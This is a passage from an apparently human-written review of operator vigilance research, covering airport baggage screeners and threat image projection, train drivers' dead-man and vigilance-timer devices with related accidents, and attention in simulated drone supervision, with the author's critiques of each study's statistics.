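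Detection falls much less if only a few of the planted images are obvious fakes. If the observer could recognise a third of them, about one in 75 of the remaining bags would contain a weapon, and the observer would detect about 53 per cent of real threats instead of 58. Detection would fall to about 11 per cent only if the observer could recognise 99 of every 100 planted images.

One-third is close to what screeners report. In their 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about how they could tell that an image was planted. Five said that the software sometimes put the weapon in an impossible or odd position. None had noticed a noise or a delay when a planted image appeared. The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 planted images from 14 machines at a European airport. By their ratings, 24 per cent of the images had visible flaws, or artefacts, 26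 per cent showed unrealistic situations, such as a gun lying openly in a tray, and 34 per cent had at least one of these problems. The raters were looking for flaws, though, so screeners at a busy checkpoint may notice fewer.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether the flaws make weapons easier to find. They showed the same 600 images to 83 screeners who had not taken part before. Each screener inspected 600 bags, a quarter of them with a planted weapon, and other screeners saw each of those bags without its weapon. At least 20 screeners judged each image, so the researchers could calculate how often people missed the weapon in it and relate this to the image's flaws, the angle of the weapon, the objects covering it and the complexity of the bag.

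Alignment flaws made a measurable difference, but placement flaws, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, did not. An alignment flaw means that the weapon lies at an odd angle to everything around it, for example tilted in a tray where the laptop and belt lie straight. According to the researchers, this is because an odd angle catches the eye before the viewer has identified the object, whereas viewers can see that a bomb passes through a shoe only after noticing the bomb.

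The flaw had a small overall effect. The researchers estimated that without it, screeners would miss the misaligned weapons 6.5 percentage points more often. Since about one planted image in six had the flaw, the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The researchers add that screeners who relied entirely on misalignment would find about one planted weapon in six, whereas the airport's screeners found 88 per cent. The screeners therefore cannot have depended completely on artefacts, but they may have learned to recognise particular pictures from the library.

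Easy bags distort the scores more than flawed images do. When the researchers left out nearly empty bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Someone smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a full bag. Fuller bags also hide the software's mistakes, and artefacts appeared in only 6 per cent of planted images when the bag was at least moderately complex. The researchers therefore recommend planting fewer weapons among loose items in trays and more in moderately full bags.

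The feedback creates a problem that better images cannot fix. A screener who reports something suspicious learns at once whether it was planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system has told them that nothing was planted. Yet a suspicious object can be a real bomb only if the software did not plant it. Frequent covert tests counter this assumption by teaching screeners that some threats are physically in the bag.

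### How well the scores measure screeners

If an airport uses scores to decide which screeners to retrain, the scores need to reflect ability more than luck. Luck affects the scores because the software plants different weapons in different bags, so some screeners get easier combinations. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so a reliability of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the variation is error.

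Early hit rates for cabin baggage screeners were unreliable. Hofer and Schwaninger compared the hit rates of 333 cabin screeners on odd and even days over seven months and found a correlation of only 0.33. Comparing successive periods gave correlations of up to 0.58. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, whose software used prepared images of whole bags, the correlation between odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. The cabin screeners found nearly all the fictitious weapons, so their scores differed little, and the random placement of the weapons added noise.

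Buser and colleagues later had far more data, with 1,199,838 planted images and 728 cabin screeners over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. They found that reliability grew with the number of images as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a score has reliability r₁, a score from k times as many images has reliability

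r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

The formula gives the number of planted images that a screener must see before the score reaches a given reliability. The percentages in brackets are the shares of screeners who saw too few images.

| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 images (16%) | 189 images (53%) |
| 0.8 | 159 images (25%) | 324 images (82%) |
| 0.9 | 357 images (52%) | 728 images (100%) |

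A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups of screeners, for instance when an airport evaluates new equipment. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. By the end of the four years, most of the airport's screeners saw too few planted images in six months for a reliability of even 0.8.

As the average hit rate approached and then passed 90 per cent, the differences between screeners shrank, which made their scores less reliable. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had come to know the pictures, at least 10 per cent of which the airport replaced each year. They suggest replacing the easiest pictures faster when the average hit rate nears 90 per cent.

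A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers compared projection scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests on about 470 of the screeners. The screeners found the hidden item in 79 per cent of the tests. The odds of finding it rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in projection score, equivalent to a rise from the average 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another, so this is the best evidence so far that projection scores are related to how well screeners detect real threats.

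Screeners found planted weapons more often than real ones, however, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that someone would find 90 per cent of real bombs. The link may also come partly from the screener's criterion, since someone who reports readily will do well on both planted weapons and covert tests, even with ordinary sensitivity. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data, individual screeners raised the alarm on anywhere from 0 to 19 per cent of the bags in which the software had planted nothing.

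### Attention over a working session

Researchers can also use projection scores to see whether attention fades at a real checkpoint. European Union rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes, probably because of laboratory vigilance research. In a four-month field study, Buser and her co-workers let 22 screeners at an international airport continue for up to an hour, and they stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Their 1,170 sessions covered some 250,000 bags, including more than 6,000 with planted weapons.

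The hit rate fell during a session only when screeners inspected many images per minute. At any pace, screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for hand search as the session went on. Buser interprets this as screeners saving effort by becoming more willing to pass bags. Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar pattern in 2016 at another airport, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate for planted weapons fell by 2 percentage points, and only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute.

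These declines are much milder than those Mackworth found. An X-ray image stays in view until the screener decides, so a screener whose attention lapses for a moment can still find the target, and bottles and other forbidden liquids turn up often enough to give screeners something to find. The planted weapons may also have helped. But all the screeners in these studies worked with projection, so the results cannot show how they would have done without it.

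### Does it help screeners find real threats?

The same gap affects the central claim for projection, that seeing planted weapons makes people better at finding real ones. The covert tests show only that people who are good at finding planted weapons tend to be good at finding real ones. The argument for an improvement rests on laboratory experiments in which people find a larger share of targets when targets are common, and on the finding that most planted images look real enough for the effect to carry over. The argument is good, but some of the benefit could be lost at each step, especially when the real weapon looks unlike anything in the library.

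Evidence that projection motivates screeners is even less direct. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that feedback on performance generally improves job motivation, and that screeners would otherwise get little feedback because real threats are rare. This is plausible, but they rely on general research on work and did not measure motivation at a checkpoint. Feedback could reduce motivation where airports use the scores mainly to penalise screeners.

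Airports could test the claim directly by projecting fictitious weapons into 1 per cent of bags at some checkpoints and 4 per cent at others, then comparing the results of covert tests. Both rates are within normal practice, and airports would not have to switch projection off, which regulators might forbid. For the ideal observer in the earlier example, raising the rate from 1 to 4 per cent would increase detection of real threats from 49 to 67 per cent. One airport accumulated about 1,200 covert tests in four years. Split equally between the two rates, that many tests could reliably reveal an improvement of about six percentage points. The trial would also have to count the harmless bags that screeners sent for hand search, because a looser criterion increases both detections and unnecessary searches.

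## Vigilance buttons and pedals in train cabs

Train drivers, like screeners, have to perform an added task to show that they are attentive. They hold down a pedal, or release it briefly every so often, and the train brakes if they stop doing this. The task has nothing to do with driving, whereas a screener who reports a planted pistol does what a real pistol would require.

### The pedal and the timer

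The simpler device is the dead-man pedal or handle. The driver must keep pressure on it whenever the train is moving. Releasing it applies the brakes, on the theory that a driver who dies or faints will let go. But anything heavy enough can hold a pedal down.

Railways added a timer largely because drivers could strap down a control that they only had to hold. Foot and Doniol-Shaw (2008), in *Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams*, trace the French version to 1965. Drivers on the national railway had to grip a hoop under the wheel that controlled the motors, and some strapped it in place so they could move around the cab on non-stop runs of several hours. The railway's engineers then designed a control that the driver had to release at intervals.

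*The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) gives the timing of the German equivalent. The driver holds down a foot pedal or one of several hand controls around the cab. After 30 seconds a lamp lights, after 32.5 seconds a horn sounds, and after 35 seconds the emergency brake stops the train. The driver can start a new cycle at any time before the brake applies by letting go of the control for up to five seconds. Letting go for longer also triggers the emergency brake.

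French trains allow 55 seconds of pressure and five of release, while most French trams allow 12 seconds of pressure and two of release, then sound a buzzer and brake two seconds later. Foot and Doniol-Shaw asked rail experts to justify these intervals and heard several competing explanations, including vehicle weight and braking distance. They were not persuaded, because even four seconds is long enough for a tram to run a red light and cross a junction, travelling about 44 metres at 40 km/h.

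The two devices catch different failures. The times for the timer are those of the German system.

| What happens to the driver | Pedal held down continuously | Timer with periodic release |
|---|---|---|
| Collapses and lets go | Brakes at once or within seconds | Brakes after 5 seconds |
| Collapses with a leg resting on the pedal | Does not brake | Brakes within 35 seconds |
| Puts a weight on the pedal | Does not brake | Brakes within 35 seconds |
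| Dozes but keeps up the expected action | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Is awake but overlooks a red signal | Does not brake | Does not brake |

The devices are good value as protection against a driver's collapse, since they need little more than a switch, a timer and a connection to the brakes, and they work in the dark and in a vibrating cab. None of the French tram operators whom Foot and Doniol-Shaw met could recall a case in which one had saved anyone, and the national database of tram accidents, set up in 2004, contained none when they wrote. Sudden collapse is rare, so this is weak evidence that the devices are useless, but it means that the case for them rests mostly on their design.

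### Pressing while half asleep

Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 of the German drivers, whose accounts suggest how the task becomes automatic. The drivers said that they operated the device "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it was second nature after several months. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes, dropped their heads or begun to snore, but still operated the device a few times before the horn sounded.

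Most drivers settled into releasing the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp was due, so they were not responding to a signal. A driver who releases it every 15 seconds does so 240 times an hour. Within two hours, that matches the several hundred practice trials Fisk and Schneider used to make detection automatic in the laboratory. Automatic detection was useful there because the practised task was the real one, but practising with the pedal makes a driver better only at releasing it.

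Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, write that early investigations had already shown this limitation. They cite Foot and Doniol-Shaw's analysis of tram design, a review of devices by Whitlock, Pethick and Mills (2005), *Driver vigilance devices*, and a paper by Berdal, Gadmer and Richard, which treats the limitation as already known to practitioners. Earlier, Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had recorded how drivers used the device on an electric locomotive. They also measured brain waves and eye movements in people who operated a copy of it in a laboratory and during monotonous car journeys. The train drivers had developed a spontaneous rhythm that let them operate the device correctly even when their alertness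 was low.

Peter and colleagues also describe car journeys, which are the most informative part of this work because they included a real task that could go wrong. People drove at night on dull roads while operating a simulated version of the device. Their brain waves and blinks showed phases of low alertness, and their driving became markedly worse, but they kept operating the device satisfactorily, even though they had no previous training with it.

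In the laboratory, Peter and colleagues put people in a dark, silent chamber for 160 minutes with their eyes closed and nothing to do but work the pedal. One person's brain waves showed drowsiness and light sleep for long stretches, yet this person still released the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. The recordings also showed a short burst of arousal beginning just before each release, so people were not working the pedal in their sleep, but they drifted off again within seconds. The researchers judged that people would have been extremely unlikely to react properly to anything unexpected between releases.

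The published recordings show that someone can satisfy the timer while dozing, but they were made in a dark chamber, where conditions are very different from those in a cab. They are also only examples, with no count of how often this happened, so they don't show how many drivers do it. Foot and Doniol-Shaw quote a 1991 study by Mollard and colleagues that was closer to the job. It found that during phases of low vigilance, people failed to respond to speed limits and stop signals while still working the pedal. Their releases also became longer and more frequent. A recorder might use that change as an early sign of drowsiness, but a timer accepts any release under the limit.

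According to Foot and Doniol-Shaw, the French engineers' original specification required that drivers be able to operate the control unconsciously, so that the constant repetition would not burden them. The device was meant to detect a driver's collapse and prevent cheating. People in the industry began to describe it as a check on vigilance only later, perhaps because managers found it awkward to tell drivers that they were permanently suspected of cheating.

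### Hinton, Waterfall and Rouen

On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National freight train passed a red signal near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. According to Traingeek (2011), a railway blog, the freight train was exceeding its 50 mph limit when it passed the signal warning it to prepare to stop, and it did not slow down for the red one. The freight train's leading locomotive had a dead-man pedal but no acknowledgement timer.

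The Canadian government appointed a commissioner, whose findings appear in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986). The commission examined the signals at length and ruled out a malfunction (chapter *Signal System*). According to the encyclopedia article *Hinton train collision*, the commission concluded that the crew had failed to stop because of incapacitation or other unknown factors. The commission also found it unacceptable that the railway's policies had let a man in the engineer's state of health take charge of a freight train.

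Many engineers found the pedal tiresome to hold down and put a heavy object on it, often a worn-out brake shoe, according to UrbanToronto's *Hinton train collision*. The crash destroyed the locomotive, so investigators could not tell whether this crew had done the same. The train would have kept running if the engineer had collapsed with a brake shoe on the pedal, collapsed with his foot on it, or been awake but inattentive. A timer would have stopped the train if he had collapsed early enough, but probably not if he had been awake and inattentive.

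On 31 January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his train left the track on a curve at nearly twice the speed limit. He and six passengers died. The Special Commission of Inquiry, led by Peter McInerney, concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down, so it did not stop the train. Foot and Doniol-Shaw write that the only medically valid assumption is that an incapacitated driver releases the control. The accident is a counterexample, because a limp body lets go of a handle but can keep pressing a pedal.

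The pedal they recommend, used on Saint-Étienne's trams, partly avoids this problem. Drivers keep it pressed halfway, where they feel resistance, and the emergency brake comes on immediately if they press harder or let go. A heavy leg or a brake shoe could easily push it too far. Drivers can maintain the steady pressure as a background task, and a driver who stamps on the pedal or jerks a foot away in an emergency stops the tram. Foot and Doniol-Shaw add that cheating is unlikely on a tram because it stops every couple of minutes and a supervisor can board at any stop. That argument does not apply to a freight train at night.

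Discomfort gives drivers a reason to cheat, and engineers can reduce it. Older German drivers blamed the pedal for back and leg pain, and French tram drivers developed disorders of the hand, wrist, arm and shoulder from a handle that combined the dead-man control with the throttle. In Britain, a survey of 950 Southern Railway drivers identified the pedal as a key concern. *Driver-Centred Safety Device*, from the British rail regulator ORR, lists their complaints that the pedal was awkwardly angled, took too much force and was off centre. Southern tested new positions and forces with 20 drivers before specifying a replacement.

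On 30 August 2004, a tram in Rouen, northern France, ran into another tram standing at a station. Investigators considered a sudden illness but thought it much more likely that the driver had become drowsy. He had operated the vigilance timer at least twice without seeing the tram in front of him.

### What a press proves

When a driver waits for the lamp and then responds, the response shows that someone is in the cab, can see a bright light and can move a foot. It requires no knowledge of the line ahead, because the lamp looks the same whether the next signal is green or red. Bainbridge objected to the compulsory log on the same grounds, though a driver working the pedal does not even have to look at an instrument.

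A driver who responds quickly may still be inattentive. In *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving*, researchers gave participants a laboratory test of sustained attention and monitored their heart rate and breathing. Participants sometimes slipped into an automatic mode, and just before an error their responses tended to be faster and their heart rate lower. The researchers had predicted that performance would decline over the session, but it did not, so these were momentary lapses rather than a steady decline in vigilance.

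On some timers, ordinary driving counts as activity. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) describes the one on British mainline passenger trains, which gives a warning after 60 seconds without activity and allows five more seconds for a response. On such systems, the actions that count typically include moving the power controller or brake handle and sounding the horn, according to *The Ultimate Safety Net* on the trade site Railway News.

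Letting control movements reset the timer suits a busy driver better. Moving the brake is meaningful work, and it shows that the driver is active without adding a task. The German drivers said that most emergency brakings happened during slow running and shunting, when they were too busy to attend to the pedal. The system was stopping alert drivers while letting drowsy ones continue. If control movements had reset the timer, many of those stops presumably wouldn't have happened. Drivers would also make fewer separate presses, which would strain their legs less and make them less likely to develop a rhythm.

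On a long, quiet stretch the advantage disappears, because the driver has nothing to do except press the button. Automation makes such stretches more common. At Grade of Automation 2, the train accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver handles the doors, keeps watch and intervenes if something goes wrong. Without throttle and brake movements to reset it, a timer designed for ordinary driving relies on the button for most of the journey.

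Railway News describes varying the interval at random so that drivers cannot anticipate the prompt. This should help only if unprompted presses do not reset the timer, since otherwise a driver can press every 15 seconds and never get a prompt. Even then, the driver would only have to notice the prompt. Mok also criticises the delay. At 125 mph, a train travels about 3.6 kilometres in the 65 seconds before the brakes come on. To stop a train whose driver has overlooked a red signal, a railway needs equipment that detects the signal and applies the brakes whatever the driver is pressing.

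### Measuring the driver directly

Researchers are trying to replace the press with measurements of the driver's body. Bosch and colleagues tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and another six on a real train in Saxony, on a line closed to other traffic. Each drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a demanding memory task, and drove for another 15 minutes. In the simulator, average sleepiness on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 5.5, but drivers missed about as many dead-man reminders after the task (0.43) as before it (0.47). This agrees with the German experiments but adds little to them, because 5.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale and the drivers were far from falling asleep.

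In both settings, breathing slowed and the time between heartbeats became more variable, as the researchers expected, which suggests lower arousal. Brain waves, blink length and skin conductance showed no clear pattern of fatigue. The researchers recommend heart and breathing sensors as the most promising, but none of their statistical tests was significant.

With only six drivers, a significant result on the real train was almost impossible. Even if all six change in the same direction, the usual two-sided test gives a probability of 1 in 32, or 0.031. The researchers corrected for several comparisons, and correcting for just two lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The simulator had enough drivers to show a consistent effect but still produced no significant result. No group rested instead of doing the memory task, so the changes may simply reflect two hours of sitting.

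In the real cab, vibration broke USB connections, and several wireless sensors running at once overloaded the Bluetooth link. Blink data was available for only three of the six drivers and heart data for five.

Cameras also have problems. For the US Federal Railroad Administration, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a fixed camera on nine passenger locomotive engineers, five of whom also wore eye-tracking glasses. The engineers drove a simulated night run of about four hours with no station stops. When engineers were not wearing the glasses, the camera tracked their eyelids well, which is useful for detecting drowsiness. But it tracked pupils poorly for more than half of every session, so it could not reliably show where an engineer was looking.

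Engineers also shifted in their seats or stood up, particularly as they tired, so the camera lost track of their faces when the data mattered most. Adding cameras would help but cost more. The glasses moved with the wearer but slipped, and they failed to track one engineer's pupils for five minutes. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system, in its current form, could support a reliable minute-by-minute assessment.

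These failures occurred in a simulator, which lacked the vibration and changing sunlight of a real cab. Neither project produced a detection or false-alarm rate for drowsiness on a working railway. A company that connected such a sensor to the brakes today would not know how many sleeping drivers the sensor would miss, or how often it would stop a train whose driver was alert.

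## Long quiet shifts in drone supervision

Operators of military drones spend most of a shift watching aircraft that fly themselves. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, shifts on the US Air Force's Predator drone could last up to 12 hours, and the aircraft often stayed over one house until somebody came or went. Unlike a train driver, who has to respond to a timer every minute or so, a drone operator may have nothing to do for hours, with colleagues, phones and snacks within reach. Mary Cummings and her laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a series of experiments on what people do with that much spare time.

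### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart (2010) describes the main experiment in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles (a ship, an aeroplane and two helicopters, one of them armed) that searched a map for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles planned their own routes. The operator chose places to search, identified each target in a window that popped up when a vehicle found one, approved missile launches and answered text messages from a command centre. Hart made the mission slow on purpose. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets existed, with one becoming findable each hour.

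The planning software also prompted the operator to review a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. This was meaningful work because the operator could change the proposed schedule, and the vehicles followed the version the operator approved.

Hart tested 39 people, three at a time in one room but on separate missions. Software failures left usable data for only 30. Their average age was 23, and 43 per cent had military experience. They could read, eat, talk, check their phones and use the internet on a second monitor. Each earned $125, and the best scorer won a $250 gift card.

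Compulsory work took up an average of 1.87 per cent of the four-hour mission, or about four and a half minutes. Participants were busy for 11.4 per cent of it, or 27 minutes, because they also added searches, revised schedules without a prompt and edited target labels. The group with prompts every 10 minutes had more compulsory work than the others, but total busy time did not differ reliably between groups, so Hart could not compare three levels of workload as planned.

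Hart used video to classify participants' attention as directed when they only watched or used the simulation, divided when they kept their eyes on it while eating, talking or playing a game on the same screen, and distracted when they ignored it. On average, their attention was directed for 34 per cent of the time, divided for 22 per cent and distracted for 44 per cent. Individuals' directed attention ranged from 10 to 75 per cent of the time. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

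*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased over the four hours, even though people were paying less attention. Practice may explain this. Prompts are also easy to notice, so a fast response to one is poor evidence that the operator would spot a fault that came without a prompt.

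The work that participants made for themselves had mixed effects. Busier people tended to find targets and destroy hostile ones sooner, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well. In Hart's statistical model, each extra percentage point of busy time was associated with a drop of 0.64 points in the share of time that vehicles tracked their targets, or about eight points across the experiment's range of roughly 5 to 18 per cent busy time. Hart attributes this to operators repeatedly interrupting an automatic planner that tracked best when left alone. Busier people also answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately, which suggests lower situation awareness, or knowledge of what was going on. Giving operators real control can therefore keep them occupied but make part of the job go worse. These are correlations, though, and a keen participant may both create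 extra searches and find targets quickly.

### How the best performers spent their time

Hart looked closely at the eight people with the best combined scores for finding and destroying targets.

| Rank | Directed | Divided | Distracted | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
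| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student who did not play video games, rarely spoke and watched almost constantly. One of the two people sharing her room slept for nearly half an hour. But the top eight were distracted for 41 per cent of the time, only slightly less than everyone else, and two of them ignored the simulation for more than two-thirds of the mission.

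The man who came second, only about 1 per cent behind the winner, spent about two hours debating politics with another participant. He turned back to his screen about once every 86 seconds. The woman he was debating was not among the top eight. During breaks in the conversation, he checked on his vehicles while she looked at a project on her own laptop.

Hart gave everyone the same distractions and let them choose how much to indulge, so the experiment cannot support MIT News's summary that operators performed better with a little distraction. Among all 30 participants, those with more directed attention tended to score better, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and just missed the usual threshold for significance. People who did best at destroying hostile targets were directed for 38 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did worst. The weaker claim that some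 people did well despite a great deal of distraction is more believable.

The scoring also favoured people who switched back and forth, because it measured how long they took to find a target relative to how long the target was available. If a target was available for two hours, looking away for 86 seconds used up about 1 per cent of that time. In the same 86 seconds, a train at 125 mph travels 4.8 kilometres.

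### Low workload and performance

Hart also concluded that low workload does not necessarily lower performance. Psychologists often assume that it does, citing the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. She compared her participants with people who had used the same simulation in an earlier ten-minute experiment that kept them busy for 30 to 70 per cent of the time. The quiet missions produced both the best and the worst results. More than a third of her participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody in the earlier experiment managed, but five destroyed none.

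Much of this pattern could come from the number of targets, because destroying all or none of them is more likely when there are fewer. The quiet mission had two hostile targets and the busy one had five. If everybody in both experiments had a 60 per cent chance of destroying each target, 36 per cent of people would destroy both targets in the quiet mission and 16 per cent, or about five people out of 30, would destroy neither. In the busy mission, only 8 per cent would destroy all five and 1 per cent would destroy none.

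The missions also differed in length and vehicle speed, and 16 of the 39 people in the quiet experiment had already taken part in the busy one. Hart writes in her results that the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the law at low workloads, but she writes in her conclusion that the law does not hold there. The data support only the first statement. They do show that good performance is possible on a long, dull mission.

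### Chimes that asked only for attention

The laboratory next tested whether regular alerts could get other people to switch their attention as the second-best performer had. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, describes him as distracted for about 45 per cent of the time and directed for 37 per cent, the reverse of Hart's figures.

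Nine MIT students each supervised the vehicles for four hours on each of two days, once with alerts and once without, in random and balanced order. Each alert was four short chimes, like a doorbell, played over wireless headphones. The experimenters programmed the alerts in advance to become more and less frequent in a regular wave, regardless of the mission or what the operator was doing.

The chimes required no response, not even a button press, whereas Hart's prompts presented a schedule that needed a decision. Someone who looked at the screen after a chime would often have found nothing to do, and several participants were confused by chimes that came while they were already using the simulation.

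Scores were slightly lower with the chimes than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People divided their attention in nearly the same way in both sessions. One reason is that these students hardly needed reminding, since they were directed for 64 per cent of the time and distracted for only 12 per cent. The experiment also had only nine people, so it could not have reliably detected anything but a very large benefit.

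Mkrtchyan and colleagues argue that the alerts helped the participant who was least attentive in the session with chimes. He was distracted for 31 per cent of that session and was the only participant whose attention rose and fell with the number of alerts. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them.

This evidence is thin. His score was lower with the chimes than without, although that may be because he had them in his first session. He beat the average partly because the other participants did a little worse with chimes. Even if the chimes affected nobody, testing nine people separately at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one apparent effect about 37 per cent of the time. The researchers proposed repeating the experiment with people who have trouble paying attention, and asked whether alerts should depend on what the operator and the mission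 are doing.

### When performance fades

Hart's operators had four targets in four hours, too few to trace a decline in performance from minute to minute. Experiments with more frequent events can trace one. In one experiment, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones for two hours and handled about two small tasks a minute. In the hardest task, they checked whether software had marked the enemy tanks in a picture but not the friendly ones, which looked very similar. The software was right 87 per cent of the time for half of the students and 60 per cent of the time for the rest.

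With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks stayed steady for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see that their drones had nearly finished their routes. With the better software, the decline was shorter. Performance fell much less on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map. Students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes.

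Students on the tank task accepted too much of the software's advice at first and too little by the end, even when it was usually right. The researchers had expected tired people to save effort by agreeing with the software more often. They suggest that judging the advice was itself work, which tired students avoided by ignoring it. Operators who stop paying attention may therefore ignore good automation as well as fail to catch bad automation.

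Performance declined sooner in a study for the US Army, *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), which gave 22 soldiers a simulated four-hour drone mission with either 4 or 19 events a minute. Under both loads, performance began to decline after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45. Even the lighter load was far busier than Hart's. The soldiers also had to go without caffeine for at least 16 hours beforehand, which many working operators would not do.

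In a second session, some of the soldiers had a secondary task and others wore a visor that gave off bright light. Kelley and colleagues found insufficient evidence that either helped. The pandemic had limited recruitment, and the 22 participants were split between the two remedies and a control group, with about seven in each, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

### Where robot operators look

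A designer who knew what draws an operator's eyes could try to stop one robot from distracting the operator while another needs help. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) describe a tool they built to identify what draws each operator's gaze. It tracks the operator's gaze during a short session, then replays some of the moments when the operator looked from one camera view to another and asks why. Language models group the answers into patterns, suggest explanations for further gaze shifts and write a summary, which the operator can correct. Zhou and colleagues call the result an attention profile.

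The researchers tested 12 people who were new to the task. Each watched eight minutes of recordings of two robots doing household jobs or searching a hallway for a missing person, with three camera views per robot. To measure what attracted attention, the researchers divided each activity's share of the attention shifts toward a robot by that activity's share of the time. If gripping takes up 10 per cent of the session and attracts 20 per cent of the shifts, it scores 2. Fine hand movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

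People who watched the same kind of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.24 across all scenes. What people attend to therefore seems to depend heavily on the job they are doing, and an attention profile from one setting may be of little use in another.

One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck and interested again when it seemed to discover something. This is a problem for an operator, because a stuck robot is most likely to need help. A robot could counter this by signalling clearly that it has stopped making progress.

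The experiment can't show how attention changes during a long shift. Eight minutes is too short, and the researchers had told participants to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked. Several participants doubted their own explanations, and one could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the answers as accounts the participants endorse, and do not claim to have found the true causes. They also did not test whether anyone watched better after seeing their profile.

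### Breaks, rotation and permitted distraction

None of these experiments compared permission to look away with a rule against it, so they don't show that either policy is better. But few people seem able to watch constantly, which is an argument against requiring it. Hart's participants could compete for a prize, yet they watched with undivided attention only a third of the time.

Regular relief has better support, since Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance. The soldiers' results allow an estimate of how often relief should come. Suppose that performance stays level for 15 minutes, falls steadily until 45 minutes and then stays at the lower level, and that each fresh operator starts at the original level. The average loss then depends on the length of each turn.

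| Length of turn | Average loss, as a share of the full decline |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 4 hours | 88% |

On these assumptions, relieving operators every two hours avoids only a quarter of the loss, while relieving them every half hour avoids most of it. But each new operator has to catch up, and a drone operator who needed as long as Bainbridge's plant operators would have little of a half-hour turn left. Two people who alternate on the same mission in the same room might avoid this, because the resting operator would already know most of what had happened. That doubles the number of operators, unless one resting operator can relieve several others.

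Permitted side activities have much smaller drawbacks. Cummings told MIT News that occasional busywork or distraction might help productivity by keeping an operator engaged. The difference between the two debaters suggests that the activity should be easy to drop and that the operator should return to the right screen often. Useful work on the mission, such as checking images the vehicles have already collected, would be better than a phone if it did not disturb the automation.

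Whether side activities are safe depends mainly on how the operator learns that something has happened. In Hart's simulation, the vehicles detected targets themselves and a window popped up, after which the operator only had to recognise a simple symbol. An operator could read a book and still do this job well by looking up often enough. A Predator crew waiting for a person to leave a house gets no such alert and has to notice the event in the video, so they may miss it if nobody is looking when the door opens. For that work, short turns at watching the video are better than letting operators read on duty.

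The participants also limit the conclusions, though perhaps less than the task does. Hart's group had considerable military experience and was about the right age for the job. But the nine students in the chime experiment directed their attention to the task for nearly twice as much of the time as Hart's participants, on almost the same mission in the same laboratory. The gap is too large to be chance. The students' higher pay may have contributed, and so may the kind of person who volunteered, since the students were less prone to boredom than the average American. An air force that wanted to know how long its crews could keep watching would have to measure them on its own missions.

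Selecting operators by personality looks premature for the same reason. Cummings found that conscientiousness was common among her best performers, though she worried that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. Among the 131 students who checked tanks, no personality trait predicted performance better than chance.

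## Handing control back at intervals in flight simulators

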